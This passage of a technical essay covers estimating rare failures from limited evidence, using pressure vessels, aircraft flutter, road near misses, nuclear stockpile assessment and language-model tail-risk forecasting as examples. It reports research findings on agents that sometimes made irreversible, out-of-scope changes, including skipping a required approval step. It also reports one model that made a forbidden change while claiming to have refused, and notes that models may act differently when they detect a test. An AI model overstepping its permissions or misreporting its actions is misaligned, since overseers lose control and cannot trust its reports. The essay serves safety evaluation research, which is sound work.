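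Updates to the system raise the same problem. Zhao and colleagues consider a new version of a car whose predecessor drove 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs 170 million, far more than the old version needed. The assessor started with a strong prior belief in the old version's design, but the case for the new one depends on a comparison that has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. Developers replace AI models often, so it matters a great deal how much of an old model's record they can reuse.

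### A failure rate is not a boundary

Even if every assumption holds, the 3/*n* rule limits the failure rate under past conditions. That rate is an average over the pressures at which the operators ran the vessel:

failure rate = Σₓ (share of batches at pressure x) × (chance of a burst at pressure x)

No batch in the log ran above 7.0 bar, so the chance of a burst at 7.4 bar has no effect on the overall chance of a burst per batch calculated from the log. If the operators adopt the inferred limit of 7.5 bar and run one batch in ten at 7.4, the overall chance in world B is 10% per batch, a hundred times the upper bound they calculated from the log.

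The evidence can be weak even within the old range. If only 300 of the batches reached 6.9 bar, the record supports an upper bound of about 1%, not 0.1%, on the failure rate at 6.9 bar and above. Operators could learn more from each batch by recording not only bursts but also near misses or strain in the metal, which a count of safe batches omits.

Engineers can safely try a batch at 7.4 bar in a simulation, where they can also make rare failures common. However, the result depends on the simulation being accurate.

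For software, we may not even know which direction leads towards the boundary. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some measurable stress gets too high. A language model might refuse a million ordinary requests for dangerous information and comply with one unusual wording. The million refusals put an upper bound on the failure rate for requests like those in the test, but someone who wants the information will keep trying different wordings until one works.

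### AI agents that do damage only sometimes

Many tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, run each task only once or a few times. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, August 2026) examined how much damage such tests miss. The study covered 2,128 runs by nine models on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT-management systems. Each run began with a fresh copy of the database. Afterwards, a program compared the final database with the original and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside the scope of its task.

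In one task, an agent had to stop and wait for a review board's approval before making a change. Models from all six families in the study did damage on this task, at rates from 1 run in 16 to 12 in 16. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage in 5 of 32 runs and completed the task correctly in the other 27.

No model did damage on every run of any task, so a single run could miss the problem. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage during development of the test, a single run would miss it 80% of the time on average. In a separate group of models that Khurdi reserved for confirmation, the average was 57.5%, but it came from five combinations, fewer than the eight the study plan required.

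The equation for the vessel also gives the number of runs needed to catch intermittent damage. At Claude Opus 4.6's observed rate of 15.6%, the chance of seeing no damage is still about 51% after four runs and does not fall below 5% until the 18th:

(1 − 0.156)¹⁸ ≈ 0.047

The same arithmetic applies to the tasks on which the study found no damage. Each model attempted 14 of the 20 tasks only eight times in the main protocol, and eight clean runs are compatible with a damage rate of up to 31%. The number of tasks with observed damage fell from seven for the smallest model to one for each of the four most capable, but some tasks with no observed damage may still have been unsafe.

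Khurdi's results show that one clean run is poor evidence of safety when a model's behaviour varies. They don't show how common intermittent damage is in ordinary use, because Khurdi designed the tasks to produce it.

Tests are much easier to repeat on an AI model than on a pressure vessel, since developers can run many copies at once. A million independent runs without a violation would establish, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about three in a million. If users made 100 million similar requests a day, that rate could still produce 300 violations a day. That might be tolerable if each violation were a wrongly edited database entry, but not if each were a catastrophe.

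With so many trials, the weakest point may be how testers recognise a violation. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that once fast simulated testing can supply enough tests, doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging results become more important. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs which don't distinguish false alarms from missed hazards can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

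In Khurdi's study, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while stating that it had refused. Anyone who relied on the model's statements would have recorded those 12 runs as safe refusals.

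## Extrapolating from measurements taken short of the limit

A strain gauge fixed to the vessel's wall lets operators measure how much the metal stretches in each batch. Suppose the gauge reads 1.0 unit at 5 bar, 1.2 at 6 bar and 1.4 at 7 bar, and the steel gives way at 1.6. The strain rises by 0.2 units per bar, so a straight line through the readings reaches 1.6 at 8.0 bar.

This prediction is correct in world A. In world B the gauge gives the same three readings, because the crack stays shut at those pressures. Just above 7.2 bar the crack begins to open, the strain climbs from 1.44 to 1.6 within a tenth of a bar, and the vessel bursts at 7.3 bar.

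Small measurement errors also grow as the line is extended further past the readings. If the readings at 5 and 7 bar were each off by 0.05 in opposite directions, the predicted limit could be as low as 7.6 bar or as high as 8.7 bar, even for a vessel with no crack.

### Aircraft flutter

Flight testers have used this kind of reasoning for decades to avoid flutter, a vibration that can destroy a wing. It occurs when the airflow feeds energy into the wing faster than the structure can dissipate it. At each test speed, the crew shakes the wing and measures its damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away. Flutter begins when the damping of at least one mode of vibration falls to zero. Testers plot damping against airspeed, extend the curve to zero, and stop increasing speed well before that point, often when damping falls to 3%.

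Unfortunately, damping can hold steady as the speed rises and then collapse, which engineers call explosive flutter. In 1964, Zimmerman and Weissenburger proposed a quantity that usually declines more gradually. It describes a wing that bends and twists, with frequencies ω₁ and ω₂ and decay rates β₁ and β₂ for the two motions. When both are lightly damped, the *flutter margin* is approximately

F ≈ (ω₂² − ω₁²)² · β₁β₂ / (β₁ + β₂)²

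*F* is positive while the wing is stable and zero when either motion loses its damping. In classical flutter, the two frequencies move towards each other as the speed rises, so *F* can fall while the damping still looks adequate. In theory, *F* is a quadratic function of the pressure of the oncoming air, so three good measurements are enough to estimate the pressure at which *F* reaches zero.

Test flights rarely get close to flutter, so engineers seldom find out whether such predictions were right. Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, was able to check predictions against the true limit. NASA had attached an expendable experimental wing, 46 centimetres long and weighing 1.2 kilograms, to an F-15 and flown it faster and faster until flutter destroyed the wing at about 460 knots.

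The wing's damping showed no trend towards instability until about 350 knots, three-quarters of the speed at which it broke. Lind tested four methods that rely only on flight data, including damping extrapolation and the flutter margin. With data from below 350 knots, their predictions were scattered, and some gave no valid speed. They converged on the correct speed once the data included higher speeds.

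Lind also made separate predictions for each Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound. At Mach 0.65, three of the four methods produced no usable prediction, and the fourth predicted flutter at 2,867 feet per second, against a reference value of 749. At Mach 0.80, the flutter margin method predicted 870 feet per second, against a reference value of 871. The other three predictions were 11 to 15 feet per second too high, which is a small error but could make an unsafe speed appear safe.

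Poor data were part of the reason. At low speeds the bending motion was hard to excite, so Lind had at most two good readings for a curve that needed three. The margin also assumes that two particular motions combine to cause the flutter. An aircraft with five modes of vibration has ten possible pairs, and testers may not know which one causes the flutter.

A fifth method, the flutterometer, starts from a theoretical model of the wing. It widens the model's range of uncertainty until the range covers the measured vibrations, then finds the speed up to which every version of the model in that range stays stable. It needed very little data, and its predictions were between 8 and 19 feet per second too low at every Mach number. However, the wing fluttered only near Mach 0.80, and the reference speeds elsewhere came from modelling. Lind suggested starting with the flutterometer and relying more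 on the other methods as the aircraft got closer to the predicted limit.

### How far to go next

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm that calculates which point to test next. It searches for the best setting of a system without trying any setting whose result would fall below a safety threshold. One application was electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting causes pain.

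SafeOpt represents the unknown result with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over smooth curves. After a few measurements, the process gives an estimate and a confidence interval for every setting, with narrower intervals near the measured points. SafeOpt certifies new settings by essentially the rule described earlier for the rover, using the lower end of the confidence interval at an already certified setting and a constant *L*, the fastest rate at which the result can change. It then tries the setting with the widest interval among the certified settings that might be the best or might help it certify more.

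For the vessel, the result could be the strain left before the steel gives way, with a threshold of zero. Suppose this reserve is 0.2 at 7.0 bar, with a lower bound of 0.18. The operators have seen the reserve fall by 0.2 per bar and cautiously set *L* to 0.3. SafeOpt then certifies every pressure up to 7.6 bar, because 0.18 divided by 0.3 is 0.6. In world A, a reading at 7.6 bar with the same uncertainty would extend the range to 7.8 bar, and further readings would bring it close to 7.9 without a burst. In world B, the first step to 7.6 bar destroys the vessel. A valid *L* there would have to be at least 1.6, eight times the slope the operators measured.

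Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting. The proof assumes that *L* is correct, that the starting settings are safe, that the measurement noise is bounded, and that a second constant, *B*, limits how complicated the unknown curve can be. If *L* is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the algorithm cannot detect the error before it tries an unsafe setting.

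Operators can't solve this by measuring *L* first, because estimating it takes measurements at settings that must already be safe, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) describes a variant whose safety depends only on *L* and a bound on the noise, and suggests deriving *L* from physics or a detailed simulation. An engineer can at least defend a number that has a physical meaning. But the derivation has to model the actual vessel, including its crack, because a calculation for a sound vessel would give a slope of about 0.2.

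### From near misses to crashes

Road-safety researchers want to predict crashes without waiting years for enough of them to happen. Near misses are generally thousands of times more common. A standard measure of how close a near miss came to a crash is *time to collision*, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept the same speed and course. Time to collision is zero when the vehicles crash.

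*Extreme value theory*, the statistics of unusually large or small values, provides a way to extrapolate to zero. Researchers choose a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters closer than that. They then fit a curve to how quickly these become rarer as the time shrinks. The share of them that come closer than the threshold by at least *y* seconds is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

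where σ sets the scale of the curve and ξ its shape. Setting *y* to 1.5 gives the share that would end in a crash. If ξ is negative, the curve stops altogether at *y* = σ/|ξ|, and anything beyond that point has a predicted probability of zero.

Farah and Azevedo (2017), in *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory*, used this approach on 1,287 overtaking manoeuvres that 100 volunteers completed in a driving simulator. When fitting the curves, they left out the nine manoeuvres that ended in a collision. They explain that the theory implicitly assumes a process "sufficiently smooth to enable extrapolation to unobserved levels".

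In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) compared crash predictions with police records for five intersections in Leeds. They made the predictions from near misses in five one-hour traffic simulations per intersection, with simulated drivers based on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. When they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, they predicted 4.25 crashes a year at the most dangerous intersection, where the police had recorded 2.67. At three others, they predicted 1.79 against a recorded rate of 1, 0.49 against 0.33, and 0.24 against 0.67.

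All five predictions were within the 95% confidence intervals for the true crash rates. That is encouraging for a method that used no crash data from the sites, but the intervals were wide because the police had recorded only 17 crashes at the five intersections in three years. At the most dangerous intersection, any prediction between 1.15 and 5.25 would have counted as a success.

The results also depended on how the researchers handled the data. When they combined the five hours of data before fitting, the average error fell slightly, but only three of the five predictions were within the intervals. At one intersection, the fitted curve stopped about 0.2 seconds short of a collision, which implies that crashes there are impossible, although the police had recorded two.

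With simpler simulated drivers that follow fixed rules, the method gave no useful predictions. Counting crashes directly in the more realistic simulation was even worse, implying 47,304 crashes a year at the most dangerous intersection. The drivers in that simulation had learned from many near misses but few or no crashes.

Near misses can predict crashes only if both have the same causes. A driver who brakes late may stop just in time or just too late, so the first outcome is evidence about the second. A driver who has fallen asleep doesn't brake at all, and counting other drivers' late stops doesn't show how often that happens. Farah and Azevedo cite an earlier recommendation to analyze different types of situation separately instead of asking in general whether near misses represent crashes.

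### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A refusal from a language model doesn't show how close the model came to complying. A model generates its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability of the harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. It can show how close the model is to complying even if every answer in a test was harmless.

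Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share that exceed a given score tends to fall linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

As an invented example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the highest score rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a chance of about 0.4%, the riskiest of 100,000 about 3%, and the riskiest of a million about 13%. Developers who saw only the original test would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

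Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 queries for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time.

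The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The absolute errors were small because most of the probabilities were tiny. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, produced forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

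The combined risk across all queries matters, as well as the risk from the riskiest one. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and found that it could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful answer.

The test queries and the later queries came from the same source, and the later set was at most 1,000 times larger. Real users send billions of queries, and people who want harmful information change their wording when a model refuses.

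Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability that a model gives any answer an automated judge rates as harmful, a more realistic measure than the probability of a single harmful sentence. They altered a copy of the model to make it less safe, sampled its answers, and weighted each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the copy was. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, but the method requires access to the model's internals.

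Single answers were as misleading here as single runs were in Khurdi's tests of agents. The model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. Ordinary rewording had an even larger effect. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand when a different program rephrased the request.

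Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70%. But this was an easy test of extrapolation, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. Each request also had 25 versions, which the researchers split at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found much less reassuring results with real user messages. They took messages marked as toxic from a public collection and used Jones and colleagues' method to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 messages was too low by a factor of about 60 for 2,050 others.

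Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions that can fail: that the line stays straight beyond the test data, and that the test includes the kinds of query that will turn out to be riskiest. Their example is a prompt that occurs once in 100 million queries and usually makes a model comply with a forbidden request. A test of a million queries would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion queries after release would contain about 100. A line fitted to the million test queries could be perfectly straight and still not reflect those prompts.

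They propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly divide a large set of queries into a small "test" and a large "deployment", and train the model so that its results on the test predict its results in the deployment. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

The training could also have made the forecast accurate by making the model worse. In an experiment without the main safeguard, the forecast error fell, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. With the safeguard, the risk fell sharply. Developers would still need a large and varied set of queries for the training, and the experiments don't show that a model would remain predictable on a kind of attack missing from that set.

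*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) tested whether the shape of the extremes, the ξ in the near-miss formula, helps distinguish models on a common test of toxic language. For four open models, it added nothing to simpler statistics. This doesn't refute Jones and colleagues' method, which uses the extremes differently, but it suggests that researchers should check a fitted shape before putting much trust in it.

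### The assumption of continuity

All of these methods assume that no new failure mode appears between the last measurement and the limit. A developer who sets a warning level below a capability threshold similarly assumes that a model's abilities won't jump past both between two tests.

One common check is to hide the highest readings and predict them from the lower ones. The vessel's readings at 5 and 6 bar predict a strain of 1.4 at 7 bar, which matches the gauge. This check would detect a line that had already begun to bend, but the vessel passes in both worlds because the crack has not yet opened at 7 bar.

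Measuring closer to the limit makes surprises less likely, and it made a large difference for the NASA wing. But those testers could see the change in damping at 350 knots, with more than 100 knots to spare. In world B, the warning would begin only a tenth of a bar before the burst, and an operator raising the pressure in steps of half a bar would never see it.

The best evidence that a trend will continue usually comes from knowing why things fail. Engineers understand how steel stretches and how cracks grow, so they know to inspect the welds even when strain readings follow a straight line. Researchers know much less about why language models fail. Jones and colleagues support their straight line with a theorem about the maximum values of large samples and an analogy to the way models improve predictably with more training. Both are reasons to extend the line to more queries of the same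 kind, but not to an attack that nobody has invented yet.

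## Violations in simulation

A simulated vessel can burst repeatedly without hurting anyone, so engineers can run it past 7.0 bar, make its valves stick far more often than they do in the plant, and study what happened before each burst. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, calls road tests of self-driving cars "the ultimate arbiter of safety" but points out that no engineer would want to be responsible for a test that killed someone. Designers have therefore come to rely on simulation.

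Simulation is better at showing whether a system crosses a given line than at showing where the line should be. A simulated vessel bursts at the pressure its equations imply. If the engineers modelled a sound vessel, it will hold at 7.4 bar in every run, even though the real vessel in world B will burst at that pressure.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) starts from a safety rule that somebody has already written down, such as that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Testers then vary the *disturbances*, which are things in the environment that can push the system towards a violation, such as wind or the behaviour of other drivers. They may want to find any disturbances that cause a violation, find the most likely ones, or estimate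 how often violations will happen. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) covers these sampling methods before formal ones.

### Estimating the rate of rare failures

The simplest method is plain Monte Carlo, which means drawing disturbances at random with realistic frequencies, running the simulation many times, and counting the failures. Suppose the vessel's operators want to know how often a new controller would let the pressure pass 7.0 bar. In simulation, the peak pressure of a batch follows a normal distribution with a mean of 6.5 bar and a standard deviation of 0.1 bar. A peak above 7.0 bar is more than five standard deviations above the mean, which happens in about 2.9 of every ten million runs. Estimating that rate to within about 10% takes around 100 failures, or 350 million runs. At one second per run, a single computer would need 11 years.

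*Importance sampling* makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(x) be the probability density of disturbances *x* in realistic conditions. The testers draw from a different distribution, *q*(x), that produces more failures, and estimate the real failure rate as

(1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · 1[run i fails]

where *N* is the number of runs and the last term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure that is a thousand times more common under *q* than in realistic conditions counts as a thousandth of a failure.

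For the vessel, the testers could draw peak pressures from a normal distribution centred on 7.0 bar, with the same standard deviation. Half the runs would then fail. A run that peaks at 7.0 bar would get a weight of 3.7 in a million, and one at 7.1 bar would get 2.5 in 100 million. About 570 runs would give the same precision as 350 million plain ones. Analysts can also apply such weights to existing records.

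The difficulty is choosing *q*. Corso and colleagues show that the ideal choice would produce only failures, in proportion to their real frequencies, but constructing it requires knowing the failure rate that the testers want to estimate. Practical methods approach it in stages. *Multilevel splitting*, for example, keeps the runs that came closest to failing, starts new runs from variations on them, and repeats this until some runs fail. If the chance of passing each of seven stages is 11.6%, the chance of passing all seven is just under three in ten million, but testers can estimate the chance for each stage with a few hundred runs.

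Testers can also look for failures in earlier, less safe versions of a learned system, assuming that the final version fails in related ways. This could work well for AI models, because developers save copies throughout training, but it might miss failures that appear only in the final version.

The estimate is valid only if *q* can produce every kind of failure that realistic conditions can. Suppose the simulated pressure can also pass 7.0 bar because a valve sticks, but the testers draw from a distribution in which valves never stick. The estimate then leaves out those failures, no matter how many simulations the testers run. If sticking valves are possible under *q* but too rare, a few runs with very large weights will dominate the estimate. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a warning that *q* is a poor choice. However, a failure that never turns up in the sample produces no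 weight, so testers can miss a whole kind of failure without seeing this warning.

### Searching for the most likely failure

A failure rate doesn't show engineers what to fix. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a violation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies it to prototypes of ACAS X, software that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend.

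The search uses reinforcement learning to control the pilots' manoeuvres when they are not following a warning. At each time step, it selects a manoeuvre and adds the logarithm of that manoeuvre's probability to a running score. A near-collision occurs if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the flight ends without one, the search subtracts the closest distance between the aircraft from the score, so closer passes are penalised less and the search is guided towards near-collisions.

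Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search favours the most probable of the failures it finds. Suppose pressure in the vessel could pass 7.0 bar in two ways. In the first, a valve sticks, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and an alarm fails, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. In the second, three independent lapses occur, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The first route scores −16.1 and the second −13.8, so the search favours the second, which is ten times as likely.

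Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18. With equal computing time, the search found more near-collisions the longer it ran, while plain Monte Carlo found none. With three aircraft, they found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, the software gave all three aircraft the same climb rate, so following it did not separate them. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it.

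The researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to near-collisions and then steered the pilots towards them, so the 18% is not a collision rate. Many of the failures required very unusual flying, such as a sudden climb towards another aircraft just as it was about to pass.

The search also does not show that the other 82 encounters were safe. A near-collision might have been impossible from those starting positions, or the search might have missed it. Corso and colleagues describe ways to measure how thoroughly a set of tests covers the possible disturbances. One is *dispersion*, the radius of the largest gap between tests. A small gap is reassuring if similar disturbances have similar effects, but testers can measure gaps only among the disturbances the simulator includes.

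Lee and colleagues' simulator had noiseless sensors and pilots who obeyed every instruction perfectly after a fixed delay. It also omitted the effect of earlier alerts, which make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so the researchers expected sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft to be even rarer than their model predicted.

Such errors may matter less when testers compare two systems in the same simulator. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for flight paths on which ACAS X allowed a near-collision and the older system, TCAS, did not, and found 28. They also searched 2,700 encounters for the reverse and found 39. ACAS X was also safer in large simulations with ordinary sampling, reducing the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%.

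### Accelerated testing of automated vehicles

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined importance sampling with reinforcement learning to test self-driving cars. They based the surrounding traffic on large records of real driving, and most of the simulated cars always behave normally. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that the car posing the greatest risk makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

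The researchers then give each crash a weight. For each time step, they divide the probability of the other cars' manoeuvres in normal traffic by the probability of the same manoeuvres in the hostile traffic. The weight is the product of these ratios over the whole drive.

Training the network is difficult because almost nothing that happens on the road is relevant to a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data, which cut 99.78% of the time steps in their basic experiment.

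That experiment tested an automated car over 400 metres of a simulated two-lane highway. In normal traffic, the car crashed about 1.6 times in ten million drives, so estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million tests. In the hostile traffic, it crashed in 0.32% of drives, and the same precision took an average of about 91,000 tests, a 2,100-fold speed-up. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common, but the speed-up was smaller because their unequal weights made each one less informative.

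The weighted results also matched normal traffic in crash type and impact speed, within the precision of the tests. A different training scheme, which learned from the traffic it was currently generating, produced more and more crashes but underestimated the real crash rate. Testers therefore can't judge the method by how many failures it finds.

Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks and added virtual traffic to what its software perceived, so any crash would be with a virtual vehicle. The estimated crash rates reached the required precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each for normal traffic. Because the tests used a real car, the researchers did not have to simulate its steering and brakes.

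However, all these speed-ups are measured against another simulation. Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased because its estimates agree on average with those from their simulated normal traffic. They argue that this traffic represents the real world because it comes entirely from real driving data. But they mainly varied the other vehicles and the road layout, and left weather for future work. If a car's cameras fail in heavy rain, neither simulation would include the resulting crashes.

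*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites evidence that real driving data can make virtual tests more realistic, but realistic driving doesn't guarantee realistic crashes. The simulated drivers in the Leeds study also learned from real traffic, yet they crashed thousands of times too often at the most dangerous intersection.

### From a simulated robot to a real one

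The *simulator gap* is the difference between what happens in a simulation and what would happen in reality. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured it directly in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. They trained a program to steer a simulated robot around eight obstacles in an arena ten metres square. In May 2026, they reported 500 trials of the same program on a physical robot of a different model, in a laboratory with a matching layout.

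| Measure | Simulation | Real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Positions that passed the safety check, all runs | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Positions that passed the safety check, runs that ended in a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

The safety score hardly changed, while collisions became nearly five times as common. This is possible because the score is the share of positions on the robot's path that pass a test, not a count of collisions. At each position, the researchers calculated the range of commands that the program might give if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. The position passed if a model of the robot's motion predicted that none of nine commands taken from that range would cause a collision before the next command.

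He and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the difficulties of physical operation, including sensor noise and delays in the robot's movements. They conclude from the steady safety score that the program keeps its safety margins in the real world. That conclusion seems too generous, because the check looks only one step ahead and assumes that the robot moves as the model predicts, so it can miss the kind of delay they blame. Even in the real runs that ended in a collision, 91% of positions passed the check.

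The 500 trials included about 40 collisions, which puts the real collision rate between roughly 6% and 11% if the trials were independent. A sample of this size can show that a simulator is wrong about common failures, but it is too small to confirm that the simulator is right about rare ones. Even if all 500 trials had been free of collisions, the 3/*n* rule would still allow a collision rate of up to 0.6%.

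### How engineers validate a simulator

A small error in how a simulation models ordinary conditions can make its estimate of a rare event wrong by orders of magnitude. Suppose the real standard deviation of the vessel's peak pressure is 0.15 bar instead of 0.1. The pressure then passes 7.0 bar in about 4.3 batches per 10,000, roughly 1,500 times the simulated rate. At 7.3 bar, where the vessel bursts in world B, the same mistake makes the simulated rate too low by a factor of nearly 80 million. Running the simulation more times would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

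The operators could catch this particular mistake by comparing the simulation with real batches. Stanford University's *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*, a course on testing in simulation, covers model fitting and validation before methods for finding failures. Engineers typically fit the simulator to some of the records and then check how well it predicts the rest, including their spread and extremes. They also check that the software solves its equations correctly and test components separately, for instance by timing a real valve as it closes.

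A simulator can pass all of these checks and still be wrong about rare events. Suppose a valve sticks in one batch in 10,000 and drives the pressure to 7.4 bar. A log of 3,000 batches has a 74% chance of containing no such event, so a simulator in which valves never stick could match the log very well. The real pressure would still pass 7.0 bar about 350 times as often as the simulated pressure.

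Some quantities a simulator needs are also hard to observe. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics, points out that a camera image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. If developers train and test a robot in the same simulator with the wrong value for friction, the robot can learn a grip that works only with that value, and the test will not reveal the problem.

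### A regress beyond the observed range

Validation is hardest where nobody has seen a failure. Engineers could build two simulators of the vessel, one with a sound weld and one with a cracked weld. Both could reproduce all 3,000 batches, but they would predict different outcomes at 7.4 bar. Choosing between them requires evidence about how the real vessel behaves above 7.0 bar, which is what the engineers wanted the simulator to provide.

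A more detailed simulator doesn't solve this, because it would need validating in the same unobserved range. Comparing several simulators helps only if their designers did not all leave out the same thing. Three simulators that model the vessel with sound welds would give matching predictions, all of them wrong in world B.

Engineers can solve this problem with evidence from outside the simulator. They can pull samples of the steel apart in a laboratory, burst a spare vessel behind a blast wall, and X-ray the weld of the vessel in use. They rely on physics to connect these results. The laboratory tests show how cracked and sound steel behave, and the X-ray shows whether the weld in use is cracked or sound.

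For an AI agent, testers can run the real model in a simulated company or computer network, much as Feng and colleagues put a real car among virtual traffic. They still have to simulate everything around the model, including the people who will use or attack it, and the model may behave differently if it detects the simulation. Some catastrophes also depend on events that such a simulation leaves out. A simulated laboratory could record that a model gave instructions for making a pathogen, but testers would need a reliable simulation of the biology to show whether the instructions would work.

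### Comparing margin with uncertainty

The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, but its weapons laboratories still assess every year whether the weapons in its stockpile would work. Failure here means that a weapon does not perform as designed, and the laboratories are not allowed to run the full test that would show whether it does. They rely instead on simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and records from past tests.

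In the early 2000s, weapons analysts began using a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties*. For each factor critical to a weapon's performance, they estimate the margin *M*, the distance between the factor's expected value and the point at which the weapon would fail. They also estimate the uncertainty *U* in that distance. They want *M*/*U* to be comfortably above 1.

The vessel's operators could do the same. Their strain readings predicted a burst at 8.0 bar, but with measurement errors the true figure could be as low as 7.6 bar. With a cap of 7.2 bar, *M* is 0.8, *U* is 0.4, and the ratio is 2, which looks safe. In world B, the vessel bursts at 7.3 bar, so the true margin is only 0.1 bar. The calculation went wrong because *U* included gauge errors but not the possibility of a crack.

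The method therefore makes a judgment explicit, but that judgment can still be wrong. Anyone who disagrees with the result can ask what *U* includes and how the analysts arrived at it. The US Government Accountability Office did this in a 2006 review and found that Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design the weapons, agreed on the principles but calculated and combined uncertainties differently. A ratio of 2 at one laboratory therefore did not necessarily mean the same as a ratio of 2 at the other. In a 2009 review, the National Research Council considered the method a valuable framework for the annual assessments.

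The laboratories can also check their simulations against the results of real nuclear tests, an advantage over anyone who simulates a catastrophe that has never happened. The United States carried out more than 1,000 of these tests before it stopped, including some in which a device did not perform as expected. But the results become less direct evidence as the weapons age and engineers replace their parts.

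## Formal proofs about learned constraints

A formal proof can cover every case that its assumptions allow, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas any number of simulations will leave some cases out. The proof needs a mathematical model of the system, an exact specification of what must never happen, and an argument that a computer can check line by line.

For the vessel, the model might include equations for how heat raises the pressure, the heater's maximum power, and the valve's slowest response. The specification might be that the pressure never exceeds 7.5 bar. The argument would show that no sequence of events in the model raises the pressure above that limit. If the controller is a neural network, the argument has to cover everything the network might do.

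### Bounding a neural network

A verifier starts with a region of inputs instead of a single one. From the lowest and highest value of each input, it calculates the range of values each neuron in the first layer can produce, then does the same for each later layer up to the output. If the worst output in the final range meets the specification, the property holds for every input in the region.

These ranges are often too wide. Suppose a tiny network in the vessel's controller takes the difference *x* between the pressure and its target, which is between −1 and 1 bar, and outputs a valve adjustment

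y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

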